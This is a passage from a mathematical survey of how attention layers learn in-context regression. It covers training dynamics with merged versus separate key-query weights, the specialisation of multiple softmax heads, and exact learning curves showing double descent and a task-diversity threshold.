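$$E_{\mathrm{att}}=E_{\mathrm{att}}^\infty+\frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{att}}}{\alpha_1},\qquad E_{\mathrm{avg}}=E_{\mathrm{lin}}^\infty+\frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{lin}}}{\alpha_1},\qquad E_{\mathrm{all}}=E_{\mathrm{lin}}^\infty+\frac{L\,\Delta_{\mathrm{lin}}}{\alpha_1},$$

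up to smaller terms. Here "att" stands for attention, "avg" for the linear classifier on averaged tokens and "all" for the one on all $Ld$ coordinates. All the constants have closed forms. The two linear classifiers approach the same error, but the one on all coordinates has $L$ times as many weights to learn and needs $L$ times as much data to get equally close. Simulations with $d=1000$ and ten tokens per prompt matched the full theory closely and showed attention ahead of both linear classifiers.

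Attention does not always perform better, even with unlimited data in the second set. If the first set was too small or the learning rates were poor, $k$ may be only weakly aligned with $\xi$. The head then concentrates on the wrong tokens, and $E_{\mathrm{att}}^\infty$ can exceed $E_{\mathrm{lin}}^\infty$.

### What is still Gaussian and what the designer adds

| Model | What is still Gaussian | What the designer adds |
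|---|---|---|
| Gabet and colleagues | the points within each cluster | the clusters and their shared covariance; for denoising, two means equally far from the origin |
| Marion and colleagues | every token, given the relevant position | exactly one relevant token, shifted along $k_*$ by an amount that grows with $d$, and a perpendicular $v_*$ |
| Duranthon and colleagues, shifted token | every token, given the relevant position | exactly one relevant token, with a shift of fixed size |
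| Duranthon and colleagues, largest score | all tokens, without exception | the rule that the largest score determines the label |
| Barnfield and colleagues | the noise in every token | a fixed number of signal tokens in each positive prompt, all containing the same vector |

In every model, the Gaussian noise is independent across tokens. Tokens depend on each other only through how the relevant ones are chosen, for example through the rule that each prompt has exactly one relevant token. In real text, by contrast, a reader can often find the important word from the meaning of the words around it.

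In the single-location and sparse-token models, the direction that marks a relevant token is also the same in every prompt, so training can store it in $k$, and the query does not affect which tokens are selected. Only the cluster model lets different queries select different parts of the same prompt, and its exact results are for infinitely long prompts.

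## Order and speed of learning with separate keys and queries and several heads

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved what gradient flow converges to for a single linear-attention head whose key and query matrices are merged into one trainable matrix. Real transformers train the key and query matrices separately, in several heads. For linear attention on Gaussian regression prompts, training them separately leads to the same solution by a different path. The error falls in several steps separated by long plateaus, and the covariance of the inputs determines the order of the steps.

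### One drop in the loss with merged weights

In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared the two parametrisations on the same task. They drew inputs from $N(0,\Sigma)$ and rules from $N(0,I)$, and used gradient flow on the population risk, starting from small random weights.

With a merged query-key matrix, a head has a label weight $c$ and a block $P$ that compares inputs with inputs. Near zero, only the lowest-order terms of the flow matter:

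$$\frac{dP}{dt}\approx c\,\Sigma^2,\qquad \frac{dc}{dt}\approx \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2P^\top).$$

Each quantity makes the other grow, so both grow exponentially at the rate $\|\Sigma^2\|_F$. If they start at size $\epsilon$, the loss stays flat for about $\ln(1/\epsilon)/\|\Sigma^2\|_F$ and then drops once. Extra heads add no further drops, because the flow keeps their blocks nearly proportional to one another.

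For $\Sigma=I$ the whole path has a formula. At time $t$ the layer performs a gradient step of size

$$\eta(t)=\frac{e^{2\sqrt d\,t}}{g\,\big(e^{2\sqrt d\,t}-1\big)+\sqrt d/\epsilon^2},\qquad g=1+\frac{d+1}{L}.$$

In the earlier example with $d=20$ and $L=40$, the final step size is 0.656. Starting from $\epsilon=0.01$, the layer takes 0.90 units of time to reach a tenth of this value and only another 0.49 to reach nine tenths. Starting from weights 100 times smaller delays the drop by 1.03 units but leaves it just as steep.

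### A staircase with separate keys and queries

Now let each head have a single key vector $k$ and a single query vector $q$, so that $P=kq^\top$ has rank one. Define

$$M=\Sigma^2-G\Sigma\Big(\sum_h c_hk_hq_h^\top\Big)\Sigma ,$$

which is zero when the heads together have reached the optimum $G^{-1}$. Each head follows

$$\frac{dc_h}{dt}=k_h^\top Mq_h,\qquad \frac{dk_h}{dt}=c_hMq_h,\qquad \frac{dq_h}{dt}=c_hM^\top k_h .$$

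At the start $M\approx\Sigma^2$. Let $\lambda_1>\dots>\lambda_d$ be the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ and $u_1,\dots,u_d$ its unit eigenvectors. If $c_h$ is positive, the part of $k_h+q_h$ along $u_j$ grows by the factor $\exp(\lambda_j^2\int c_h\,dt)$, so the direction with the largest variance outgrows the others. The flow also keeps the differences between $\|k_h\|^2$, $\|q_h\|^2$ and $c_h^2$ constant, which means that the three stay nearly equal after a small start. Setting $k=q=c\,u_1$ for the leading head therefore reduces its three equations to one:

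$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\lambda_1^2c^2\,(1-G_1c^3),\qquad G_1=\Big(1+\frac1L\Big)\lambda_1+\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{L}.$$

While $c$ is small, the solution is close to $c_0/(1-\lambda_1^2c_0t)$. It changes little for a time of about $1/(\lambda_1^2c_0)$, then rises quickly and levels off at $c^3=1/G_1$, the optimal value for this direction. The direction $u_1$ then drops out of $M$, and the remaining heads follow the same equation with $\lambda_2$ in place of $\lambda_1$.

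After $m$ directions the expected squared error is $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma-\sum_{j\le m}\lambda_j^2/G_j$. Zhang, Singh and colleagues trained four heads on prompts with 31 examples and eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for which the formulas give these values:

| Directions learned | Unexplained share of label variance | Wait for the next direction, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
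| 1 | 64% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 38% | 4 |
| 3 | 21% | 16 |
| 4 | 14% | – |

The last column assumes that every head has the same small weight at the start of the plateau before it learns. In practice, heads that have not yet learned change a little during earlier plateaus, so the timing of later drops varies more between runs. In six simulated runs, the errors at the plateaus were close to the predicted values.

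Zhang, Singh and colleagues prove that the plateaus correspond to points with zero gradient. There is one such solution for every subset of the eigenvectors, $2^d$ in all, compared with two for merged weights. Training from small initial weights visits only $d+1$ of them, adding eigenvectors in order of decreasing variance. The description of one head growing at a time is an approximation, which they support with the early growth rates and simulations. If training stops on a plateau and prompts are long, the layer performs principal component regression, which means it predicts from only the $m$ directions in which the inputs vary most.

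Merged weights have no staircase because all directions share one label weight. Every direction of $P$ starts moving as soon as $c$ has grown, though low-variance directions move more slowly. Separate weights also take longer to start growing noticeably, because three small factors must grow in each head, instead of two with merged weights. In one dimension with variance 1 and starting weights of 0.01, this delay is about 100 units of time, compared with 4.6 for merged weights.

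Heads of higher rank fall between the merged and rank-one cases. A head of rank $R$ has $R$ pairs of keys and queries that share one label weight $c$, so once the first pair has raised $c$, the others grow quickly. With eight input dimensions, the loss had eight clear plateaus for rank one, four for rank two and two for rank four. Larger starting weights shortened the plateaus, and with the largest starting weights the loss fell smoothly. Softmax layers behaved similarly in simulations, with one drop in the loss for merged weights and several for separate rank-one weights.

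The staircase also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) applies the same equations to spectral gradient flow, an idealised form of the optimiser Muon, which makes weight updates equally large in all their principal directions. With this optimiser, all heads learn at the same time. The derivation stacks the heads' keys and queries into matrices, which changes the optimiser's dynamics, but simulations without stacking show the same effect.

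### Why equal variances hide the order

If $\Sigma=I$, any set of perpendicular directions can serve as the eigenvectors, and every direction has the same growth rate, so the data don't favor learning one direction before another. Heads can still learn at different times, but only because their random starting weights differ. If they all started with the same $c$ and in perpendicular directions, they would escape at the same time, and the staircase would become a single drop.

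Zhang, Singh and colleagues also simulated inputs whose covariance had eigenvalues of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. Some runs paused between two directions of equal variance, and others did not. An experiment on isotropic inputs might therefore show several drops, but it could not show that the drops follow the principal components.

### One softmax head for each task

*Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) studies attention with several softmax heads on isotropic inputs. Each label is a vector with one entry per task, and task $i$ depends on its own group of $d_i$ input coordinates, after fixed rotations of the inputs and labels. The model has at least as many heads as tasks. Gradient flow on the population risk trains each head's key, query, value and output matrices as separate parameters, and $d$ and $L$ are large with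 a fixed ratio.

The proof starts from matrices that are diagonal in the tasks' own coordinates, with equal entries within each group. Training preserves this form because the inputs are isotropic. Flipping the sign of one coordinate in every input, together with the matching coefficient of the rule, changes neither the labels nor the distribution of the data. An off-diagonal entry of the gradient involving that coordinate would change sign, so it must be zero. Rotations within a group also leave the distribution unchanged, which keeps the entries in the group equal. Two numbers per task then describe a head: $p$, the diagonal entry of its query-key matrix for that task, and $c$, its label weight.

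With unequal variances, the sign-flip argument works only along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, and the rotation argument fails. Each task must then be described by a separate number for every direction, and the softmax couples all of these numbers. If the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ mix the coordinates of different tasks, even the diagonal form no longer holds.

Training begins with a warm-up, during which one head comes to dominate each task. All heads start with the same small $p_0$, but for each task one head has the largest $c$. Because $c$ and $p$ speed up each other's growth, this head's lead widens. The starting weights thus determine which head learns which task, and the allocation never changes.

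Next comes a sudden improvement. Let $s=p\sqrt{d_i}$ be the standard deviation of the leading head's logits for a typical query, $a_i$ the variance of the task's coefficients up to scaling, $\phi_i$ one plus the ratio of noise to signal in the labels, and $d_k$ the key dimension. Since $c$ adjusts much faster than $p$, Chen and colleagues replace it by its equilibrium value. In rescaled time this gives

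$$\frac{dp}{dt}\approx\frac{a_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\cdot\frac{1-s^2}{2+r+1/r},\qquad r=\frac{\phi_i\,d_i\,e^{s^2}}{L\,s^2}.$$

For small $p$, the ratio $r$ is very large and the right side is close to $a_iLp^2/(\phi_i\sqrt{d_k})$. As in linear attention with separate keys and queries, the growth is proportional to the square of the weight, so the task has to wait for a time of about

$$T_i=\frac{\phi_i\sqrt{d_k}}{a_i\,L\,p_0}.$$

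Chen and colleagues prove that the task's loss stays on the order of its initial value until shortly before $T_i$. Shortly after $T_i$, the loss is within a constant factor of the lowest that one head can reach. $T_i$ is later when the labels are noisier and earlier when the prompts are longer.

In the final stage $p$ approaches $1/\sqrt{d_i}$, where $s=1$. To bring the relative error of the weights below $\delta$, training needs additional time proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)$, so convergence is exponential. The theorem covers very long training times but not infinite ones. The unexplained share of the task's signal is then about

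$$\frac{e\,d_i\phi_i/L}{1+e\,d_i\phi_i/L}.$$

This is the compromise near $s=1$ that the effective-token calculation gave for a single head. It does not appear in Boursier and Boyer's infinite-prompt flow, but here $d/L$ stays fixed, so large logits still increase the error. A single head with several tasks would have to divide a total logit variance of about 1 among them. Giving each of $H$ equal tasks its own head makes the error about $H$ times smaller when prompts are long compared with $d$.

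### Pairs of softmax heads on one task

In the theorem of Chen and colleagues, each task ends up with one effective head. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) instead trained several heads on one task from ordinary random starting weights. They used isotropic inputs with $d=5$, 40 examples per prompt and label noise with a tenth of the signal's variance, and trained for 500,000 steps with the Adam optimiser.

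Every head ended with a query-key block close to $pI$ and a label weight $c$ of the same sign as $p$, although nothing in the setup forced the weights to be diagonal. A single head reached $p=0.52$ and $c=1.42$. The large-$d$ formulas of Chen and colleagues give 0.45 and 1.63, whose product is nearly the same as that of the trained values. The two-head model had one positive head, with $p\approx0.13$ and $c\approx3.5$, and one negative head, with both signs reversed. A four-head model had one positive head, two negative heads that shared the same role, and one head with weights near zero. All models with at least two heads made nearly the same predictions and had lower error than the single-head model.

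A Taylor expansion explains the advantage of a pair. For small $p$, a head with weights $(p,c)$ outputs

$$c\,\bar y+\frac{cp}{L}\sum_{i=1}^L y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)^\top x_q+O(cp^2),$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages over the prompt. Adding the head $(-p,-c)$ cancels the average label and the second-order terms and doubles the middle term. What remains is one gradient step on centred inputs, which He and colleagues call debiased gradient descent. The two trained heads give a step size of $2cp\approx0.91$, close to the 0.86 that is best for linear attention on these prompts.

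A single head cannot use such small logits, because the large $c$ would amplify the random average of the labels. In a pair of heads this average cancels, so the logits can be small, with a standard deviation of about 0.29, and almost all tokens contribute. This nearly removes the factor of $e\approx2.7$ in the error of a single head. Chen and colleagues exclude this solution by starting with equal keys and queries. The flow keeps them equal, so $p$ is always a square and cannot be negative.

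The diagonal pattern appeared early in training. Afterwards the size of $p$ rose and then fell, while $c$ grew steadily. To explain these changes, He and colleagues assume the diagonal pattern seen in the experiments and analyse an approximate loss for the remaining numbers, so they do not prove convergence from a random start.

They also report that softmax heads handle longer test prompts better than linear attention does. The linear attention in that comparison lacks the factor $1/M$, and including it would remove the problem. In further experiments with anisotropic Gaussian inputs, the heads performed a preconditioned gradient step. With several tasks and enough heads, different heads served different tasks. When there were more tasks than heads, but fewer than twice as many, some heads served several tasks at once.

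### When heads specialise in the single-location model

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) study several heads on a variant of single-location regression in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*. In this variant, the shift that marks the relevant token is a combination of a few fixed hidden directions, and the combination changes between prompts. The layer must output the relevant token itself. Each head has one trainable vector $k_h$ and outputs a softmax average of the tokens, and the layer outputs the unweighted mean of the heads' outputs.

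Training uses stochastic gradient descent with fresh prompts at every step. As $d$ goes to infinity with the other sizes fixed, the loss depends only on a few order parameters, which are the overlaps of the heads with the hidden directions and with one another. In the limit of small learning rates, these overlaps follow a closed gradient flow.

In the main example, the shift has two parts, one constant and one with a random sign. At a random start, all overlaps are of order $1/\sqrt d$. The gradient there points towards the average shift, so all heads move together in the direction of the constant part. The duration of this unspecialised phase does not depend on $d$, but the phase requires on the order of $d$ prompts.

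The direction with the random sign averages to zero, so heads with no overlap with it are at a saddle point. A small overlap grows like $e^{\kappa t}/\sqrt d$ for some rate $\kappa$ and becomes noticeable after a time of about $\ln d/(2\kappa)$. The heads separate along this direction only after that, so specialisation requires on the order of $d\ln d$ prompts. In a simulation with $d=10{,}000$, two heads began to learn the constant direction at time 1 and the random-sign direction at about time 10. The theorem assumes a weak average shift and small starting weights, but the same two phases appeared in simulations outside these limits.

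After the heads specialise, ordinary softmax still makes the weights in each head add up to one, so a head tuned to the wrong shift outputs an average of tokens that is mostly noise. Softmax-1 adds a constant to the denominator, so a head can output almost nothing. Sagitova and colleagues also propose Bayes-softmax, which divides the exponentials in each head by their average total across all heads, so a head with a poor match contributes less.

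Bayes-softmax can reach the lowest possible error in this model. If the shift has finitely many equally likely values of equal length, Bayes' rule gives token $i$ a probability proportional to a sum of exponentials, one for each value. Bayes-softmax can compute these exponentials with one head per value, and its joint normalisation turns them into probabilities. This argument depends on Gaussian noise, as does the one for a single softmax head on the simpler single-location task.

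### Faster training through preconditioning

A low-variance direction slows down training, but a change of variables can reduce this effect. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* uses one for a regression task in which the rule is the same throughout, so the layer does not learn from labelled examples in the prompt. The data are $n$ pairs with $x\sim N(0,\Sigma)$ and $y=\Phi x+\text{noise}$, and all $n$ inputs together form the prompt. With a residual connection and unlimited data, softmax attention maps $x$ to $x+V\Sigma Ux$. Its risk above the noise level is

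$$\tfrac12\big\|V\Sigma U\Sigma^{1/2}-(\Phi-I)\Sigma^{1/2}\big\|_F^2=\tfrac12\big\|\tilde V\tilde U-(\Phi-I)\Sigma^{1/2}\big\|_F^2,$$

with $\tilde V=V\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $\tilde U=\Sigma^{1/2}U\Sigma^{1/2}$. In the new variables the task is to factorise a fixed matrix, and $\Sigma$ no longer stands between the factors. Gradient descent on $\tilde V$ and $\tilde U$ amounts to preconditioned descent on the original weights. The algorithm, called Hera, estimates the covariance from the data and repeats the change of variables in every layer.

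When a restricted version, Hera-PSD, starts from small Gaussian weights, its excess risk provably falls exponentially with the number of steps, down to a term of order $1/n$ up to logarithms. The bound does not get worse with more layers. Unlike the gradient-flow results of Zhang, Singh and colleagues and those of Chen and colleagues, it covers finite steps on a fixed training set. However, it requires a merged query-key matrix and a symmetric positive definite target $(\Phi-I)\Sigma^{1/2}$. If $\Phi-I$ is symmetric, it must have the same eigenvectors as $\Sigma$, which is a strong restriction when the variances differ.

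In a small experiment on forecasting a nonlinear dynamical system, Hera's test error was 98.1% lower than that of the standard optimiser AdamW and 97.7% lower than Muon's. Hera-PSD's error was 87.7% lower than AdamW's, so Hera, the version without a guarantee, did better.

### Attention can learn after the output layer

Chen and colleagues found that the label weight adjusts faster than the attention. Han and Ghoshdastidar show that this order can be necessary. In their task of detecting an unknown target symbol, the strings have random length and all $d$ symbols of the alphabet are equally likely. If $\gamma_i$ is the total attention on symbol $i$ and $\beta_i$ its output weight, the prediction is $f=\sum_i\beta_i\gamma_i-1$. Its derivative with respect to the logit $\alpha_i$ of symbol $i$ is

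$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial\alpha_i}=\gamma_i\Big(\beta_i-\sum_j\gamma_j\beta_j\Big).$$

If all output weights are equal, the attention receives no gradient. Output weights that already favor the target give it a useful one.

Han and Ghoshdastidar consider one gradient step on the attention, starting from uniform attention and any output weights chosen without knowledge of the target. They prove that for some target symbol, even perfect training of the output layer afterwards leaves an error above a fixed positive constant. Training only one of the two layers also fails. Training succeeds with one step on the output layer, then one step on the attention, then further training of the output layer. Reaching a fixed accuracy this way takes on the order of $d\ln d$ training strings. In experiments on other tasks, including regression and in-context learning, this schedule usually did better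 than others that train the layers separately.

*Focus and Dilution* shows a related delay for gradient flow on Markov chains. From weights of size $\epsilon$, the other weight matrices approach a rank-one form within a time of order $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, while the query and key matrices remain of size $\epsilon$ because the linear term in their equations is zero at the origin. The two-step training of Barnfield and colleagues shows the same delay on Gaussian inputs, since their first step moves only the output vector. Attention does not always lag, however. In rank-one linear attention with small initial weights, the key, the query and the label weight stay nearly equal in length throughout training.

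### Inputs and algorithms

| Work | Inputs | Training algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Singh and colleagues | $N(0,\Sigma)$ | gradient flow on the population risk, small random start |
| *To Use or not to Use Muon* | the same regression prompts | spectral gradient flow |
| Chen and colleagues | $N(0,I)$ | gradient flow on the population risk, small diagonal start |
| He and colleagues | $N(0,I)$, with further experiments on $N(0,\Sigma)$ | Adam with fresh prompts, random start |
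| Sagitova and colleagues | $N(0,I)$ with one shifted token | stochastic gradient descent with fresh prompts |
| *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* | $N(0,\Sigma)$ | preconditioned gradient descent on a fixed training set |
| Han and Ghoshdastidar | random strings of symbols | gradient descent on the population risk, one layer at a time |
| *Focus and Dilution* | Markov chain of symbols | gradient flow, small start |

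## Exact learning curves for in-context regression

Most of the training results so far assume unlimited training prompts. Real training sets are finite, and a layer can fit one perfectly yet predict poorly on new prompts. Lu and colleagues calculated the error of a linear-attention layer trained on $B$ prompts with isotropic Gaussian inputs, in the limit of large $d$. Their formulas separate the effects of three ways to add data: more prompts, longer prompts, and more distinct rules $w$ behind the prompts.

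### Ridge regression with about $d^2$ features

Lu and colleagues draw inputs from $N(0,I/d)$ and rules from $N(0,I)$, so the labels have variance 1 before noise of variance $\rho$. They fix $k$ rules before training, and each training prompt uses one of them at random. Once the part of $V$ that carries inputs into the prediction is zero, the layer predicts

$$\hat y=\langle\Gamma,H\rangle,\qquad H=x_q\Big[\frac dL\sum_{i=1}^L y_ix_i^\top\;\;\;\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^L y_i^2\Big],$$

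where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The $d\times(d+1)$ matrix $\Gamma$ holds all the weights that matter, and $H$ depends only on the prompt. Training $\Gamma$ on squared error with a penalty on large weights is therefore ordinary ridge regression with $d(d+1)$ features. It has a closed-form solution, so the question of whether gradient flow gets stuck does not arise.

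Counting unknowns gives the natural scale of each quantity. Every training prompt supplies one equation for the $d(d+1)$ entries of $\Gamma$, so the layer needs on the order of $d^2$ prompts. Within a prompt, every example supplies one equation for the $d$ entries of $w$, so $L$ should grow in proportion to $d$. The number of rules $k$ should do the same, because $k$ rules span at most $k$ directions. Lu and colleagues therefore let $d$ go to infinity while keeping three ratios fixed:

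$$\alpha=\frac Ld,\qquad \kappa=\frac kd,\qquad \tau=\frac B{d^2}.$$

The ridge solution contains the inverse of a random matrix with about $d^2$ rows, the sample covariance of the features. As $B$ grows only in proportion to the number of features, this matrix never settles down to its expectation. However, the error depends on its inverse only through certain traces, and random matrix theory shows that such traces converge to fixed numbers. After averaging over prompts, a second random matrix remains, the covariance of the $k$ training rules:

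$$R_k=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k w_jw_j^\top,\qquad m(q)=\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac1d\,\mathrm{tr}\,(R_k+qI)^{-1},\qquad q=\frac{1+\rho}{\alpha}.$$

The Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of large sample covariance matrices, gives $m(q)$ explicitly. The estimate $\frac dL\sum_iy_ix_i$ of $w$ has an error of variance about $q$ in each entry, so a larger $q$ means that the prompt contains less information about its rule.

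For a vanishing ridge penalty and $\tau>1$, the expected squared errors on rules from the training set and on new rules are

$$E_{\mathrm{seen}}=\frac{\tau}{\tau-1}\big[\rho+q(1-qm)\big],$$

$$E_{\mathrm{new}}=(1+q)\Big[1-2qm-q^2m'+\frac{(\rho+q-q^2m)\,m}{\tau-1}\Big]-2(1-qm)+1+\rho,$$

where $m'$ is the derivative of $m$ with respect to $q$. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations with $d=100$ agree closely with the formulas.

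### Double descent in the number of prompts

If every prompt has its own rule, then $m=1/(1+q)$ and the two errors coincide. Let $E_\infty=\rho+q/(1+q)$ be the error with unlimited prompts, that is, the error of the optimum $G^{-1}$ from the section on linear attention. The formulas of Lu and colleagues then simplify to

$$E=\begin{cases}\dfrac{E_\infty}{1-\tau}+(1-\tau)(1+\rho-E_\infty), & \tau<1,\\[2mm] \dfrac{\tau}{\tau-1}\,E_\infty, & \tau>1.\end{cases}$$

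These are the classical formulas for least squares with $d^2$ independent features and noise of variance $E_\infty$. The part of the target that the best layer cannot predict acts as label noise in the regression that trains the layer.

| Prompts $B/d^2$ | Error for $L=2d$, no label noise | Error for endless prompts, $\rho=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 3.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |
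| 1.1 | 3.67 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.011 |
| unlimited | 0.33 | 0.010 |

As the number of training prompts $B$ grows, the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak is at $B=d^2$, where there are just enough weights to fit every training prompt exactly. Some combinations of features then hardly vary across the training set, and fitting the noise along them takes very large weights. A ridge penalty flattens the peak. With $10d^2$ prompts, the error is 11% above its limit.

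In the earlier example with $d=20$ and $L=40$, this means 4,000 prompts. With 800 prompts the error is twice the limit, and with 360 prompts the layer does much worse than if it always predicted zero.

### Learning new rules requires about $d$ training rules

With very many prompts but only $k$ rules, training leads to

$$\Gamma_{1:d}=R_k\,(R_k+qI)^{-1},$$

apart from the last column of $\Gamma$. Along a direction in which the training rules have variance $r$, the layer uses a fraction $r/(r+q)$ of the coefficient that it estimates from the prompt. If $k<d$, there are $d-k$ directions in which no training rule has any component, and the layer ignores them. On average, a new rule has a share $1-\kappa$ of its squared length in these directions, and even an endless prompt does not help the layer to recover it.

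When prompts and training data grow together, the gap between new and seen rules becomes

$$E_{\mathrm{new}}-E_{\mathrm{seen}}\;\to\;\begin{cases}(1-\kappa)\Big(1+\dfrac{\rho}{1+\rho}\cdot\dfrac{\alpha}{\tau}\Big), & \kappa<1,\\[2mm] 0, & \kappa>1.\end{cases}$$

(Lu and colleagues have $\tau/\alpha$ instead of $\alpha/\tau$, which does not follow from their error formulas.) So there is a sharp transition at $k=d$. For finite $\alpha$ and $\tau$, the gap shrinks gradually, in proportion to $1/\kappa$ once there are many rules.

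Lu and colleagues call the regime below the transition memorisation, but the layer does not store individual rules. It stores only their covariance. The best possible memoriser is the Bayes estimator that knows all $k$ training rules and averages them, with weights

$$\exp\Big(-\frac1{2\rho}\sum_{i=1}^L(y_i-w_j^\top x_i)^2\Big)$$

for rule $j$, normalised to add up to one. This estimator does well on new rules only if some training rule happens to lie close to each of them, which requires a number of rules exponential in $d$. The linear layer needs only about $d$ because it cannot represent the memoriser.

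### Why longer prompts can increase the error

Longer prompts always reduce the error if every prompt has its own rule, but they can increase it when there are few rules and the labels are noisy. The table applies the formulas to $\kappa=0.5$, $\tau=10$ and $\rho=0.1$, with training and test prompts of equal length.

| Prompt length $L/d$ | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
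| Error on training rules | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Error on new rules | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 1.15 |

The problem comes from the $d-k$ directions where the training rules have no component. In these directions, the training features contain only estimation errors, with variance $q$. As prompts get longer, $q$ shrinks, so the regression needs very large weights on these features to fit label noise. A new rule has components in these directions, and the large weights amplify them. At $L=100d$, the error exceeds the label variance of 1.1. Lu and colleagues attribute this divergence to the vanishing ridge penalty, so a layer trained with weight decay would not show it.

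### How many rules large transformers memorise

The theory was meant to explain an experiment by Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023). *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* trained 8-layer transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on prompts with $d=8$, up to 16 examples and noise variance 0.25. The models matched the best memoriser when trained on up to about 64 rules, and as the number of training rules grew beyond that, they did increasingly better than the memoriser on new rules.

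To locate the transition, Raventós and colleagues kept the rules fixed and trained on more prompts. Below $2^{14}$ rules, the extra prompts made the models more like the memoriser and less like ridge regression, which is the best method for new rules. Above $2^{15}$ rules, the extra prompts made the models more like ridge regression, although the memoriser would have had a lower training loss. A smaller model had a threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ rules, and training it four times as long did not change this, so the threshold is unlikely to result from too little training.

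The threshold was roughly $2^{14}$ rules for $d=8$, $2^{15}$ for $d=16$ and $2^{16}$ for $d=32$. It grows in proportion to $d$, as in the linear layer, but at about 2,000 rules per dimension instead of one. A likely reason is that a large transformer can store thousands of separate rules, while the linear layer can store only a covariance matrix. Consistent with this, the threshold was lower for the smaller transformer and for the larger one trained with stronger weight decay.

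Lu and colleagues also trained transformers with two blocks of softmax attention and MLPs. In these models, the gap between new and seen rules closed slightly below $k=d$, far from the threshold Raventós and colleagues found. The two experiments use different criteria for the transition and very different amounts of training data. Lu and colleagues used $10d^2$ distinct prompts, at most 64,000, while Raventós and colleagues used about 128 million. With fewer prompts per rule, a model has less opportunity to memorise each rule.

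Every architecture that Lu and colleagues trained showed double descent. For $d=20$, 40 and 80, they found the largest number of prompts at which each model could still fit its training set, then fitted a power of $d to these numbers. The exponent was 1.87 for linear attention with separate key, query and value matrices, 1.66 for a single softmax layer, and 2.13 and 2.08 for two and three blocks with MLPs. The theory predicts 2. However, the width of every model grew with $d$, so the number of weights also grew like $d^2$. The experiment confirms that models stop fitting their data once the number of prompts exceeds some constant multiple of the number of weights, but it does not show that in-context regression needs $d^2$ prompts in a network of fixed width.

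Language models see most of their training text only once, and Lu and colleagues do not expect double descent in that case.

### Fewer prompts for anisotropic inputs

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, prove a bound for finite $d$ and inputs from $N(0,\Sigma)$. They train the matrix $A$ directly, with one pass of stochastic gradient descent over $B$ prompts. Each prompt has its own rule, so the number of tasks in their title is also the number of prompts. The expected error above the optimum is at most of order

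$$(\text{error of gradient descent on the population risk})+(\text{label variance})\cdot\frac{D}{B/\ln B},$$

$$D=\sum_{i,j}\min\Big\{1,\Big(\frac{B}{\ln B}\Big)^2\gamma^2\lambda_i^2\tilde\lambda_j^2\Big\}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the initial step size, $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, and $\tilde\lambda_j$ are those of the covariance of $\frac1L\sum_iy_ix_i$. The effective dimension $D$ is roughly the number of the $d^2$ weights, in the eigenvector basis, that have had time to change during training.

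For isotropic inputs and large $B$, $D=d^2$, and the bound is of order $d^2/B$ up to logarithms. The exact formula of Lu and colleagues gives the same rate, with an excess error of $E_\infty/(\tau-1)\approx E_\infty d^2/B$. If the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ halve from one direction to the next, the bound of Wu and colleagues becomes

$$\frac{L^2+\ln^2(B/\ln B)}{B/\ln B}$$

for noise of variance 1 and $B/\ln B$ much larger than $L^3$. The dimension has dropped out, because the layer does not need to learn weights for directions with almost no variance. Their statement that a small number of tasks is enough, whatever the dimension, applies to such rapidly decaying spectra. Isotropic inputs are the worst case.

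Wu and colleagues also conclude that the trained layer nearly matches the best possible ridge regression if test prompts are about as long as training prompts. The size of the gap depends on the noise. For $L=2d$ and noise as strong as the signal, the formulas of Lu and colleagues give an error that exceeds the noise level by 0.50 for the layer and 0.41 for ridge regression. With $\rho=0.01$, the figures are 0.34 and 0.01.

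### When test rules differ from training rules

Anisotropy can also lie in the rules. In Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, the inputs stay isotropic, while training rules come from $N(0,C)$ and test rules from $N(0,C')$. The error in the high-dimensional limit is

$$E=E_0+\frac1d\,\mathrm{tr}(C'\mathcal K),$$

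where $E_0$ depends on the test rules only through their total variance. The matrix $\mathcal K$ has the same eigenvectors as $C$. Letey and colleagues prove that, for $\tau>1$, its eigenvalues are smallest where those of $C$ are largest, so a test rule costs more if it points in directions that were rare in training.

With unlimited prompts and rules, $\mathcal K=q^2(C+qI)^{-2}$, where $q$ is now $(\rho+\mathrm{tr}\,C/d)/\alpha$. Suppose prompts have length $2d$ and no label noise, and training rules have variance 1.5 in half the directions and 0.5 in the other half. The layer then leaves 31% of the label variance unexplained on rules like those in training, 27% on test rules that lie only in the higher-variance directions, and 45% on test rules that lie only in the lower-variance ones.

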